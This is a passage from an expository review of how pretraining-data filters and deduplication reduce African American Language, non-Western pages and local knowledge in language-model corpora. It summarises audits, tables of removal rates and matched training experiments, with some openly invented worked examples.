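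Language identifiers tended to give pages from Asia low scores for English. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from content, because 29 percent of the East Asian sites were in a cluster about equipment and product quality, and such pages often list little more than names and specifications. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers after the researchers accounted for topic, length and the kind of owner. A country's economic output was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

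The low scores had two causes. The identifiers sometimes mistook the names of people, places and products for another language, and many pages really were multilingual, with translations side by side or a writer switching between languages. If a cook in Ibadan gives the steps of a recipe in English and the ingredients in Yoruba, a filter could remove the whole page. Lucy and colleagues probably underestimate the loss, because they began with pages that one identifier had already rated as more likely English than not.

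Their study and most of the other audits discussed here cover only filters for English corpora. Dodge and colleagues note that language identifiers work much better for English than for other languages, so language filtering may remove a larger share of the text written by speakers of smaller languages.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful, and developers remove texts that score above a cutoff. Unlike a blocklist, it can take context into account, but it learns what counts as toxic from examples that people have labeled. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Sap and colleagues showing that scores from Perspective API, a widely used classifier, matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tended to see AAL as more toxic.

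The Sunday post insults nobody, but if the people who labeled the training examples often marked comments containing "ain't" as rude, the classifier may have learned to give any text with that word a higher toxicity score. Deas and colleagues found that toxicity filters, like the language identifier, were less likely to keep AAL pages than white-aligned ones.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people whom texts mention instead of the people who write them. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They then applied two word lists and three toxicity classifiers to the sentences that mentioned these people, along with two quality classifiers, which score pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia or to pages popular on Reddit. "Post-colonial" is the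 paper's term for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
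| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically make women less visible in training data. But the effect on the overall balance is tiny. The C4 word list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the difference comes from the filters working as developers intend.

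The quality classifiers had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. After filtering with the one based on Reddit links, women accounted for 24.7 percent of the remaining mentions. These classifiers are also poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences but kept about 90 percent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged.

The choice of harm filter matters because the filters often disagree. Profanity-check flagged only about 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. One of the Hatebase list's five most frequent matches was "married to," a phrase that does not suggest hate speech.

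Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones tended to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. They list the reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral among those that mention no filtering of harmful text before pretraining. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open corpora, and their results may not apply to the data used to train the leading commercial models.

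### Rules about length and common words

Other filters apply simple rules to a page's form. C4's developers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in punctuation. The punctuation rule could remove most of what some people write online because they seldom use periods, whatever their dialect.

DeepMind's rules for Gopher limit length, repetition and symbols. They also check for common English words from a list of eight: "the," "be," "to," "of," "and," "that," "have" and "with." The AAL version of the Sunday sentence contains "be" and "and," while the standard version contains only "and," so the dialect has a slight advantage on this check. A very short post may still fail the length rule.

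Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed pages from some trades far more often than from others. The rules removed 42 percent of jewelry designers' pages but 16 percent of counselors', probably because a jewelry designer's page is mostly pictures and product names. Removal rates varied less between regions, from 26 percent in Northern Europe to 31 percent in Eastern Asia.

The rules removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organizations can afford editors. The other filters also tended to keep individuals' pages more often, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

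### Quality classifiers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The texts that counted as good were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They trained the classifier to tell these texts from 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl pages.

The classifier gives every word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if the phrase is more typical of the reference set and negative if it is more typical of the ordinary pages. It adds up the weights on a page to get a total s, then turns this total into a probability:

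P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the standard version of the Sunday post has a total of 0.4, and so a probability of 0.60. The AAL version contains "be cooking" and "ain't nobody," which are rare in Wikipedia and so might have weights of −0.3 and −0.5. If nothing else changes, the total falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the first version and drop the second. The weights are invented, but the example shows how a classifier can penalize a dialect without any rule about it. For GPT-3, OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed cutoff.

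Some newer filters use a language model to rate pages. FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings. The Sunday post would probably score low in either dialect because it doesn't teach much.

### School newspapers and occupations

Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Newspapers scored higher if they came from larger schools or from places that were richer, more urban and better educated. Each of these effects was small with the others held constant. For example, a doubling of local home values, or a 17 percentage point increase in the share of adults with college degrees, was associated with a 1 percentage point increase in a newspaper's average score.

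These effects can add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees. Another has 500 students and is in a fully rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 20 percent of adults have degrees. By the paper's estimates, the first school's newspaper would score about 13 points higher. But all the characteristics of schools and their surroundings together explained only 14 percent of the variation between newspapers.

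An article's subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, other things being equal. Using "I," "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9. A short personal post about Sunday dinner would therefore score low even in standard English.

Student newspapers also scored lower in counties with a larger Republican vote in 2016 (correlation −0.33), so filtering could affect which viewpoints enter a corpus. However, rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the correlation may partly reflect rurality, and it is not a measure of the opinions the students expressed.

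"High quality" in this sense has little to do with accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Among Pulitzer-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels.

In *AboutMe*, the choice of reference set largely determined whose pages did well. The table shows examples of the occupations and roles at each extreme. If a classifier treated all of them alike, each percentage would be about 10:

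| Reference set | In the top 10 percent of scores | In the bottom 10 percent of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit links | game developers 43%, game designers 39% | home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
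| Wikipedia | sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Wikipedia has many articles about classical musicians, and Reddit users often link to pages about software and games. The quality classifiers therefore seem to select for subject as much as for good writing. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but this relationship was weak. Topic generally affected scores more than the page owner's location or whether the owner was an individual.

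Lucy and colleagues did not try to identify website owners' race or gender, because few people state these on their sites and guessing could mislabel them. They also tested each filter alone, but developers usually apply several in a row, so a group that loses a little text at each step may lose much more in total.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues measured what remains after all these steps. They ran Blodgett's dialect classifier on 12 open, mostly English corpora, one of them with and without its blocklist, and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely category. They scanned most of the corpora in full and took samples from the four largest:

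| Corpus | Documents | Classified as AAL, % |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sampled) | 20.8 billion | 0.18 |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12 |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12 |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11 |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08 |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07 |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 0.03 |
| FineWeb (sampled) | 48.6 billion | 0.03 |
| Olmo-mix (sampled) | 3.1 billion | 0.02 |
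| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.01 |
| DCLM-Baseline (sampled) | 3.2 billion | 0.01 |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009 |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, is a lightly filtered pool that developers can select their own training data from. Its figure is rough, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the paper's raw counts for the sample would give 0.39 percent. FineWeb-Edu, at the bottom, is the part of FineWeb that scored high for educational value.

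For comparison, the paper estimates that about 10 percent of Americans speak AAL. Even without filters, AAL would make up a smaller share of web text than that, because many speakers use standard English when they write, especially for work or school.

A larger corpus does not necessarily contain more AAL. FineWeb-Edu has about five times as many documents as C4, but the classifier found about one-eighteenth as many AAL documents in it (15,907, compared with 280,604 in C4). Combining corpora yields fewer distinct AAL documents than the sum of their counts, because 17 percent of the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus.

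### How reliable the dialect labels are

Deas and colleagues also asked three native speakers of AAL, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to check texts that the classifier had labeled as AAL in C4. They found AAL features in fewer than half:

| Probability of AAL according to the classifier | Texts with AAL features according to the annotators, % |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7 |
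| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9 |
| above 0.9 | 23.0 |

The classifier was most often wrong when it was most confident. It was trained on tweets, and on web pages it often labeled text as African American Language (AAL) because of lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators also found that it had labeled texts in other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole, as AAL.

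C4 may therefore contain even less AAL than the table of corpora suggests. Weighted by the number of texts in each range, the annotators' results come to about 42 percent. The annotators checked only texts with an AAL probability of at least 0.5, which make up about a fifth of the documents counted as AAL in C4. The rest were counted because AAL can be the most likely of the four categories even when its probability is well below one half. The classifier may also have missed some AAL pages, so the true share could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

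Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their results have this problem too. Some of the "AAL" pages that the blocklist removed were probably keyword lists or pages about rappers, so the 42 percent removal rate may not apply to text actually written in AAL.

Deas and colleagues compared 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to keep white-aligned pages than African American Language (AAL) pages. They used pages from RedPajama-v2 with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, but in C4, fewer than a third of the texts in that range had any AAL features. The white-aligned pages were also about 50 percent longer on average, and longer pages tend to get higher quality scores. Some of the 13 filters may therefore have been giving low scores to short pages and keyword lists rather than to a dialect.

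The exceptions are also hard to explain. Two of the three filters that did not favor white-aligned pages used Wikipedia as a reference for good text, even though it is written in standard English. One of them appears to be the classifier RedPajama's developers used, yet RedPajama has the second-lowest share of AAL in the table. A filter's average score on one set of pages is evidently a poor predictor of what remains in a finished corpus.

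A cleaner test would run the filters on pairs of texts that differ only in dialect, such as the two versions of the Sunday post. The reasoning problems that Lin and colleagues had people rewrite in AAL would be a good starting point.

### The kind of AAL that remains

Much of the AAL that remains in C4 is unlike everyday speech. Annotators judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to have no human author. Others came from companies imitating AAL on social media, including an advertisement with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below."

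At least 12 percent of the documents classified as AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in the style of rap lyrics. A model that learned AAL mainly from lyrics and advertising might imitate the dialect badly and misunderstand its speakers.

The blocklist also changed which grammatical features were common. Leaving out "is" or "are," as in "he running," was the most frequent AAL feature in the version of C4 without the blocklist, but much less common in the filtered version. Pan and colleagues found that a similar omission, as in "she a doctor," was one of the three constructions that reduced models' accuracy the most. These findings are consistent with the blocklist causing some of the errors, but nobody has shown that it does.

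However, the blocklist also removed text that many speakers of AAL might not want a model to learn from. The annotators judged whether a text would be appropriate for a model to generate and whether it reinforced stereotypes about AAL or its speakers:

| | C4 without its blocklist | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate for a model to generate | 48.1% | 28.9% |
| Reinforces stereotypes | 40.7% | 24.5% |

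Even with the blocklist, more than a quarter of the AAL texts were inappropriate by this measure. Many contained misspelled or partly censored versions of banned words that the filter missed. Dropping the list would bring back more AAL, but also a larger share of texts like these.

The percentages are rough because the annotators seldom agreed on these two questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues had left both terms undefined to learn how each annotator saw them. Three annotators cannot represent all speakers of AAL, and their disagreement suggests that a developer who consulted only one speaker could get a very different answer than by consulting another.

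### Filters and sources

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAL more than the filters do. They ran the 16 filters on AAL from tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. Most filters would therefore favor natural speech over lyrics if a corpus contained both, but few transcripts of everyday AAL are available online. The test included no white-aligned conversations, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally when the kind of text is the same.

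C4 supports their view. Without the blocklist, about 0.11 percent of its documents counted as AAL, and that share would have stayed about the same if the list had removed AAL pages at the same low rate as white-aligned ones. Correcting the bias would have saved more than 100,000 documents, but AAL would still have been extremely rare.

Sources probably matter even more for English from other countries. Dodge and colleagues estimated that for every 10,000 C4 pages hosted in the United States, 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance between writers. But the differences are so large that a less strict blocklist could do little to offset them.

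Selecting educational pages from FineWeb to create FineWeb-Edu reduced the share of AAL from about 0.03 to 0.0009 percent, a roughly thirtyfold drop. Some of the lost pages were probably keyword lists that the classifier had mislabeled as AAL. Still, a strict enough quality filter can evidently matter as much as the choice of sources. With such a filter, adding conversations or blog posts in AAL would achieve little unless developers exempted them.

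## How filtering affects the trained model, and why developers keep the filters

The direct way to test what a model loses to filtering is to train two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. Counting the removed pages doesn't show this, because a model can learn much of a dialect from standard text and might never have learned a fact that appeared on only a few of those pages. Training two models is expensive, and most published comparisons measure general ability.

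### Early experiments on English text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora, C4 and the Pile. They left out C4's blocklist, then removed pages according to a quality classifier or the toxicity scores of Perspective API. After fine-tuning the models, they compared them on about 30 question-answering tests. The table gives average changes for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it:

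| Pages removed | Data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild cutoff | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict cutoff | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, mild cutoff | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strict cutoff | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering improved performance on average, even when it removed more than half of the corpus, though the strict cutoff lowered scores on questions about books by 6.7 percent. Strict toxicity filtering made models less likely to write abuse but also worse at recognizing it. Quality filtering made them better at recognizing abuse but also more likely to write it. The researchers did not test dialects.

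Xu, Pathak and colleagues did test African American Language (AAL) in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), but they changed a model after pretraining instead of filtering its data. They used four methods to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 medium. One was to continue training the model on harmless comments, which resembles training on filtered data. The others steered the model's output or chose the least toxic of ten replies.

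The methods made harmless tweets harder for the model to predict, and the effect was larger for tweets in AAL than for white-aligned tweets. Perplexity on AAL tweets was about three times that on white-aligned tweets before treatment, and almost 400 times with the strongest setting of one method. Another method roughly doubled perplexity on white-aligned tweets but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim." Human raters also found that the treated models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in AAL.

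Xu and colleagues blame the labeled comments that all four methods rely on. Those comments have the same kind of bias against AAL as the comments used to train toxicity filters. Abusive comments also often name the groups they attack, so a classifier learns to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity. But a pretraining filter could have a much smaller effect, because it leaves other examples of the dialect in the corpus, while the four methods push the finished model away from it.

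### Keeping only culturally universal text

Later experiments come closer to measuring how filters affect cultural knowledge. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, tested a filter designed to remove local text. They had a language model label 14 million web documents on a scale from "highly localized," such as restaurant reviews and festival descriptions, to "completely universal," such as mathematics and formal science. They then trained smaller models to reproduce these labels with less compute. The soup recipe from Ibadan would probably be labeled highly localized.

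The researchers took their text from levels 191 to 199 of a web corpus that Amazon had already sorted into 200 quality levels. They trained some models on all of this text and others only on its universal documents, in runs of 13.8 billion to 56.6 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks. Keeping only universal text lowered the loss on two mathematics and two programming tests, but in the longer runs it slightly raised the loss on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

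Varshney and colleagues call the harm to MMLU performance marginal. They attribute it to lost breadth, because MMLU includes law, social science and regional history. That explanation is plausible, but they did not check it by breaking the scores down by subject. Two of their other filters, which selected long-lasting texts about applying knowledge and kept about a tenth of the documents, did more damage, raising the loss on MMLU by 5.4 and 5.8 percent. Another filter that kept about as much text, but selected it for educational level and depth of reasoning, lowered the loss by 1.8 percent. The kind of text a filter keeps can therefore matter more than the amount.

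None of the five benchmarks tests knowledge of less documented cultures, so the experiment shows only that removing local text can harm broad knowledge. Varshney and colleagues also suggest using the labels to find documents in other languages with local knowledge that English sources lack, but they have not tested this.

### English-only captions

The clearest evidence of cultural harm comes from image models. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, examined the common practice of keeping only images with English captions. They trained models on English pairs, on pairs in all languages, and on the same worldwide pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model saw 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each dataset to separate real differences from chance. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

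| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Country of a photo (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Common objects (ImageNet) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Matching images to captions (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only models sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for similar Western ones, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. They were also much worse at learning to tell which country a photo came from. On household items, worldwide data made little difference until the researchers translated the captions, probably because the test uses English labels. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 27.4 points with translated worldwide data, compared with 32.5 for the English-only models.

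The worldwide models did worse on ImageNet and COCO, whose photos come mostly from Western countries. Pouget and colleagues could avoid most of this loss by training on both kinds of data. A model trained on equal parts English-only and translated worldwide data scored 48.3 percent on landmarks and 69.7 percent on ImageNet. Models trained first on worldwide data and then on English pairs kept some of their advantage on landmarks and matched the English-only models on ImageNet. The opposite order gave a worse trade-off between the two.

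The pattern held when the researchers also applied a quality filter that removed about 60 percent of the pairs. They had trained this filter on worldwide data, which may be why it did less harm than the filters Wang and colleagues tested.

### Regional knowledge in many languages

For text models, the most relevant matched experiment found no such harm. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, trained models on web text in many languages, with and without quality classifiers that kept the top 10 percent of documents. One of their tests was INCLUDE, an earlier version of *INCLUDE-2.0* with exam questions from many countries. The last column gives the range across four sets of filtered data:

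| Parameters | Text that differed between models | INCLUDE, no classifier | INCLUDE, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | all 100 billion tokens | 28.2% | 28.7 to 29.6% |
| 3 billion | last 50 billion tokens | 30.1% | 30.3 to 30.9% |
| 8 billion | last 63 billion tokens | 38.0% | 37.8 to 38.6% |

Most scores on regional exams rose slightly, but the smaller models scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the comparison began, so the filtered text made up less than 1 percent of its training.

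Sabolčec and colleagues also protected small languages by filtering each language separately and keeping its original share of the corpus, so a classifier could not replace Yoruba pages with English ones. The classifier could still favor some Yoruba pages over others, and INCLUDE mixes local questions with questions whose answers are documented worldwide.

A separate test suggests the classifier's training data affects how much cultural knowledge the model shows. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6 percent with a classifier trained on examples from about 100 languages and 59.3 percent with one trained only on English examples. The researchers did not report a score for a model that finished its training without a classifier, so this test cannot show whether filtering itself helped or hurt.

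### The missing experiment

Nobody has trained matched language models with and without a text filter and then tested them on AAL or another minority dialect, on region-embedded knowledge, or on minority opinions. The three corpora that Held and colleagues compared differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

The threshold theory of Gu and colleagues gives some idea of how filtering affects the facts a model learns. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of all pages. If it also keeps a tenth of the pages about Nigerian cooking, a training run of the same length will mention each dish about as often as before, though on fewer different pages. If it keeps only a twentieth of those pages, each dish will come up half as often, and a model would have to be about 1.8 times as large to learn the same dishes, based on the exponent Gu and colleagues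 measured. If it keeps a fifth, the dishes will be easier to learn than before. The harm therefore depends on whether a filter removes a larger share of minority text than of other text.

This theory may not hold for dialects. To find out, researchers would have to change one filter at a time, train models of several sizes for the same number of tokens, and test them on paired texts such as Lin and colleagues' reasoning problems.

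### How benchmarks hide the cost

The way developers choose filters helps explain why this experiment is missing. They usually train small models on the output of several filters, compare the models on benchmarks, and use the filter with the best results to prepare data for a much larger model. If the benchmarks contain little minority content, harm to that content barely affects a filter's scores. Good scores then give developers a reason to use the same filter again for later models.

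Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's questions concern minority cultures. A filter lowers accuracy on these questions by 20 points and raises it on the rest by 2. The overall score still rises by 0.9 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20), so the developer adopts the filter. Accuracy on the minority questions would have to fall by 38 points to cancel the gain on the rest.

The 5 percent is invented, but it is close to what Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?*, an audit of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. Only 362 of its 4,326 questions, or 8.4 percent, refer to the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, including 117 about when a municipality was founded. Zahra, Sk. and Chung traced these 117 to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4 percent. About 99 percent of the web addresses cited for the answers lead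 to English-language pages.

Zahra and colleagues also examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the conversations, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Raters also scored questions for cultural bias, but they agreed poorly on several criteria, so the language counts are more reliable.

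SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena mostly serve to compare finished models, while MMLU is more relevant to the choice of filters. The audit cites a study by Singh and colleagues, who found that 28 percent of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual version, require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9 percent of its geographic questions focus on North America or Europe. So when Varshney and colleagues removed local text and the loss on MMLU rose, the increase probably reflected mostly missing Western local knowledge. Four of their five benchmarks tested only mathematics or programming.

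Researchers may also leave out cultural tests because small models do badly on them. Sabolčec and colleagues chose their main benchmarks partly for their steady results with 1-billion-parameter models. They used CulturalBench only at 8 billion parameters because scores varied too much at smaller sizes. Avoiding noise this way is sensible, but experiments with small models can then miss harm to knowledge that only larger models would have learned.

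A filter can also select text that raises a benchmark score but isn't better in general. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages chosen by different quality classifiers. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test, but often made the models worse at predicting the "high-quality" reference texts used to train the classifiers. ARC-Easy scores were highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference text.

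Nait Saada and colleagues explain this with the quantity an ideal classifier estimates:

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

Here p(reference) is how likely a document is to occur among the reference texts, and p(web) is how likely it is to occur in the ordinary crawl. A document that is not typical of the reference texts can still score high if it is rare on the web. The documents with the highest scores also tended to resemble benchmark questions. An informal family recipe is unlikely to score high, even if it could teach a model something about food.

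The experiments with English-only captions show that the choice of benchmark can decide which filter a developer uses. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would keep the English filter, even though the results on landmarks and household items favor dropping it. Even a multilingual test can fail to show the difference. Pouget and colleagues tested the models on photos and captions from 36 language regions and found no significant difference when the captions were in English. They suspect that tourists took most of the photos of non-Western countries.

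These findings support each step of the feedback loop separately. Nobody has rerun a developer's comparison of text filters with minority benchmarks added to see whether that would lead to a different choice.

### What developers gain from filters

Developers would have good reasons to filter even if benchmarks were better. Sabolčec and colleagues cite English corpora on which models needed as few as a tenth of the training tokens to match models trained on less selective data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that 1-billion-parameter Arabic models also did better when a quality classifier selected their training text, and best with the stricter of two classifiers. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also found large gains, but the filtered corpus was too small to train a large model optimally. Filters can therefore help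 speakers of smaller languages, even though those languages have less text to spare.

A more capable model may serve minority users better even if the gap between groups widens, as the larger Llama-3 model did on reasoning problems in AAL. If a filter produces similar gains, removing it to include more dialect text could leave speakers of that dialect worse off. However, those gains would not help them with a local fact that the filter had removed from the training data.

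The same users may also be the targets of abuse that a model learns from unfiltered text. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output partly with prompts about gender, race and religion, and found that toxicity filtering reduced it. However, the filters are imprecise. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to review sentences that four common filters had judged. The annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences, while the filters often missed explicit hate speech. The 88.5 percent may overstate the usual error rate because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Models trained on strictly filtered text are also worse at detecting abuse, which can leave the same groups less protected when platforms use such models as moderators.

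The efficiency argument for filtering may weaken as training compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it when trained for long enough, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaned, educational and machine-written English, the kinds of text filters favor.

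Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models, unlike small ones, have room to learn from poor text without disturbing what they learn from good text. From experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, so developers still have reason to filter. The projection extends far beyond the experiments, and none of the tests used minority text. If the projection holds, developers could eventually keep far more dialect and local writing without reducing the model's general ability.

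Developers who dropped the filters would also keep more abusive text in the training data, and would have to control the model's abusive output after pretraining. The methods Xu and colleagues tested for this harmed the model's performance most on AAL and on text that mentioned minorities. Newer methods may do better, but a developer who drops a filter to protect a dialect would need to check that later safety training doesn't suppress the dialect again.

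## What deduplication and machine rewriting do to rare text

After a page passes the filters, deduplication determines how many copies of it stay in the corpus. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the page, so the new model may be trained on little of the writer's own wording.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Exact deduplication removes passages that repeat other passages word for word. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for matches of at least 50 tokens. They joined the whole corpus into one string and alphabetically sorted the text running from each position to the end, which puts identical passages next to each other. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times in C4.

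MinHash, a common method for finding near-duplicates, cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so the program gives each run a pseudorandom number and records only the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. The program repeats this with many different numberings and arranges the results in b bands of r rows. It flags two documents if they agree on every row of at least one band. They agree on all of a given band with probability s^r, so:

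P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 rows. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 rows (their paper swaps the letters b and r) and checked the flagged pairs with a slower comparison. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Similarity s | Flagged with 14 bands of 8 | Flagged with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
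| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that MinHash is especially good at finding pages made from a template. Many of these are advertisements, but some contain local facts. Suppose a directory uses the same 200-word description for every village, changing only five words spread through the text, such as the village's name and its market day. Two of these pages share 171 of their 221 distinct runs, so s is 0.77 and FineWeb's settings flag them 85 percent of the time. If A matches B and B matches C, FineWeb puts all three in one cluster. It keeps only one randomly chosen document from each cluster, which could reduce a directory of a thousand villages to a single page.

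Semantic deduplication removes items with similar meanings even if their wording differs. SemDeDup, a method researchers have used mainly on images, converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It groups the embeddings into clusters, treats very similar items within a cluster as duplicates, and keeps the one farthest from the cluster's center. If a developer used it on text, it might treat a passage in dialect as a duplicate of its standard English version. In Yang's tests, tweets in African American Language (AAL) and their standard English rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.9, many pairs would lose one version.

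It also matters which copy deduplication keeps. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) kept the document with the lowest perplexity in each cluster. Because models generally predict AAL less well than standard English, this rule would tend to keep the standard version whenever a cluster contained both.

### How removing copies changes a group's share

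Deduplication can raise or lower a minority's share of the corpus, depending on whose texts people copy. In both of these invented cases, deduplication leaves one copy of each text:

| Before deduplication | Minority share before | Minority share after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 majority articles in 9 copies each, 100 unique minority texts | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 50% (100 of 200) |
| 900 unique majority articles, 100 minority texts in 9 copies each | 50% (900 of 1,800) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

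The first case is like hundreds of sites reprinting news agency stories while nobody copies local blogs. The second could be a small language whose online text is mostly hymns, song lyrics and one translation of scripture.

If all the texts are equally long and the training run stays the same length, deduplication makes a fact from one of the minority texts appear five times as often in the first case and a fifth as often in the second. Either change could move the fact across the threshold frequency. A model would have to be about four times as large to make up for a fivefold drop, based on the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured.

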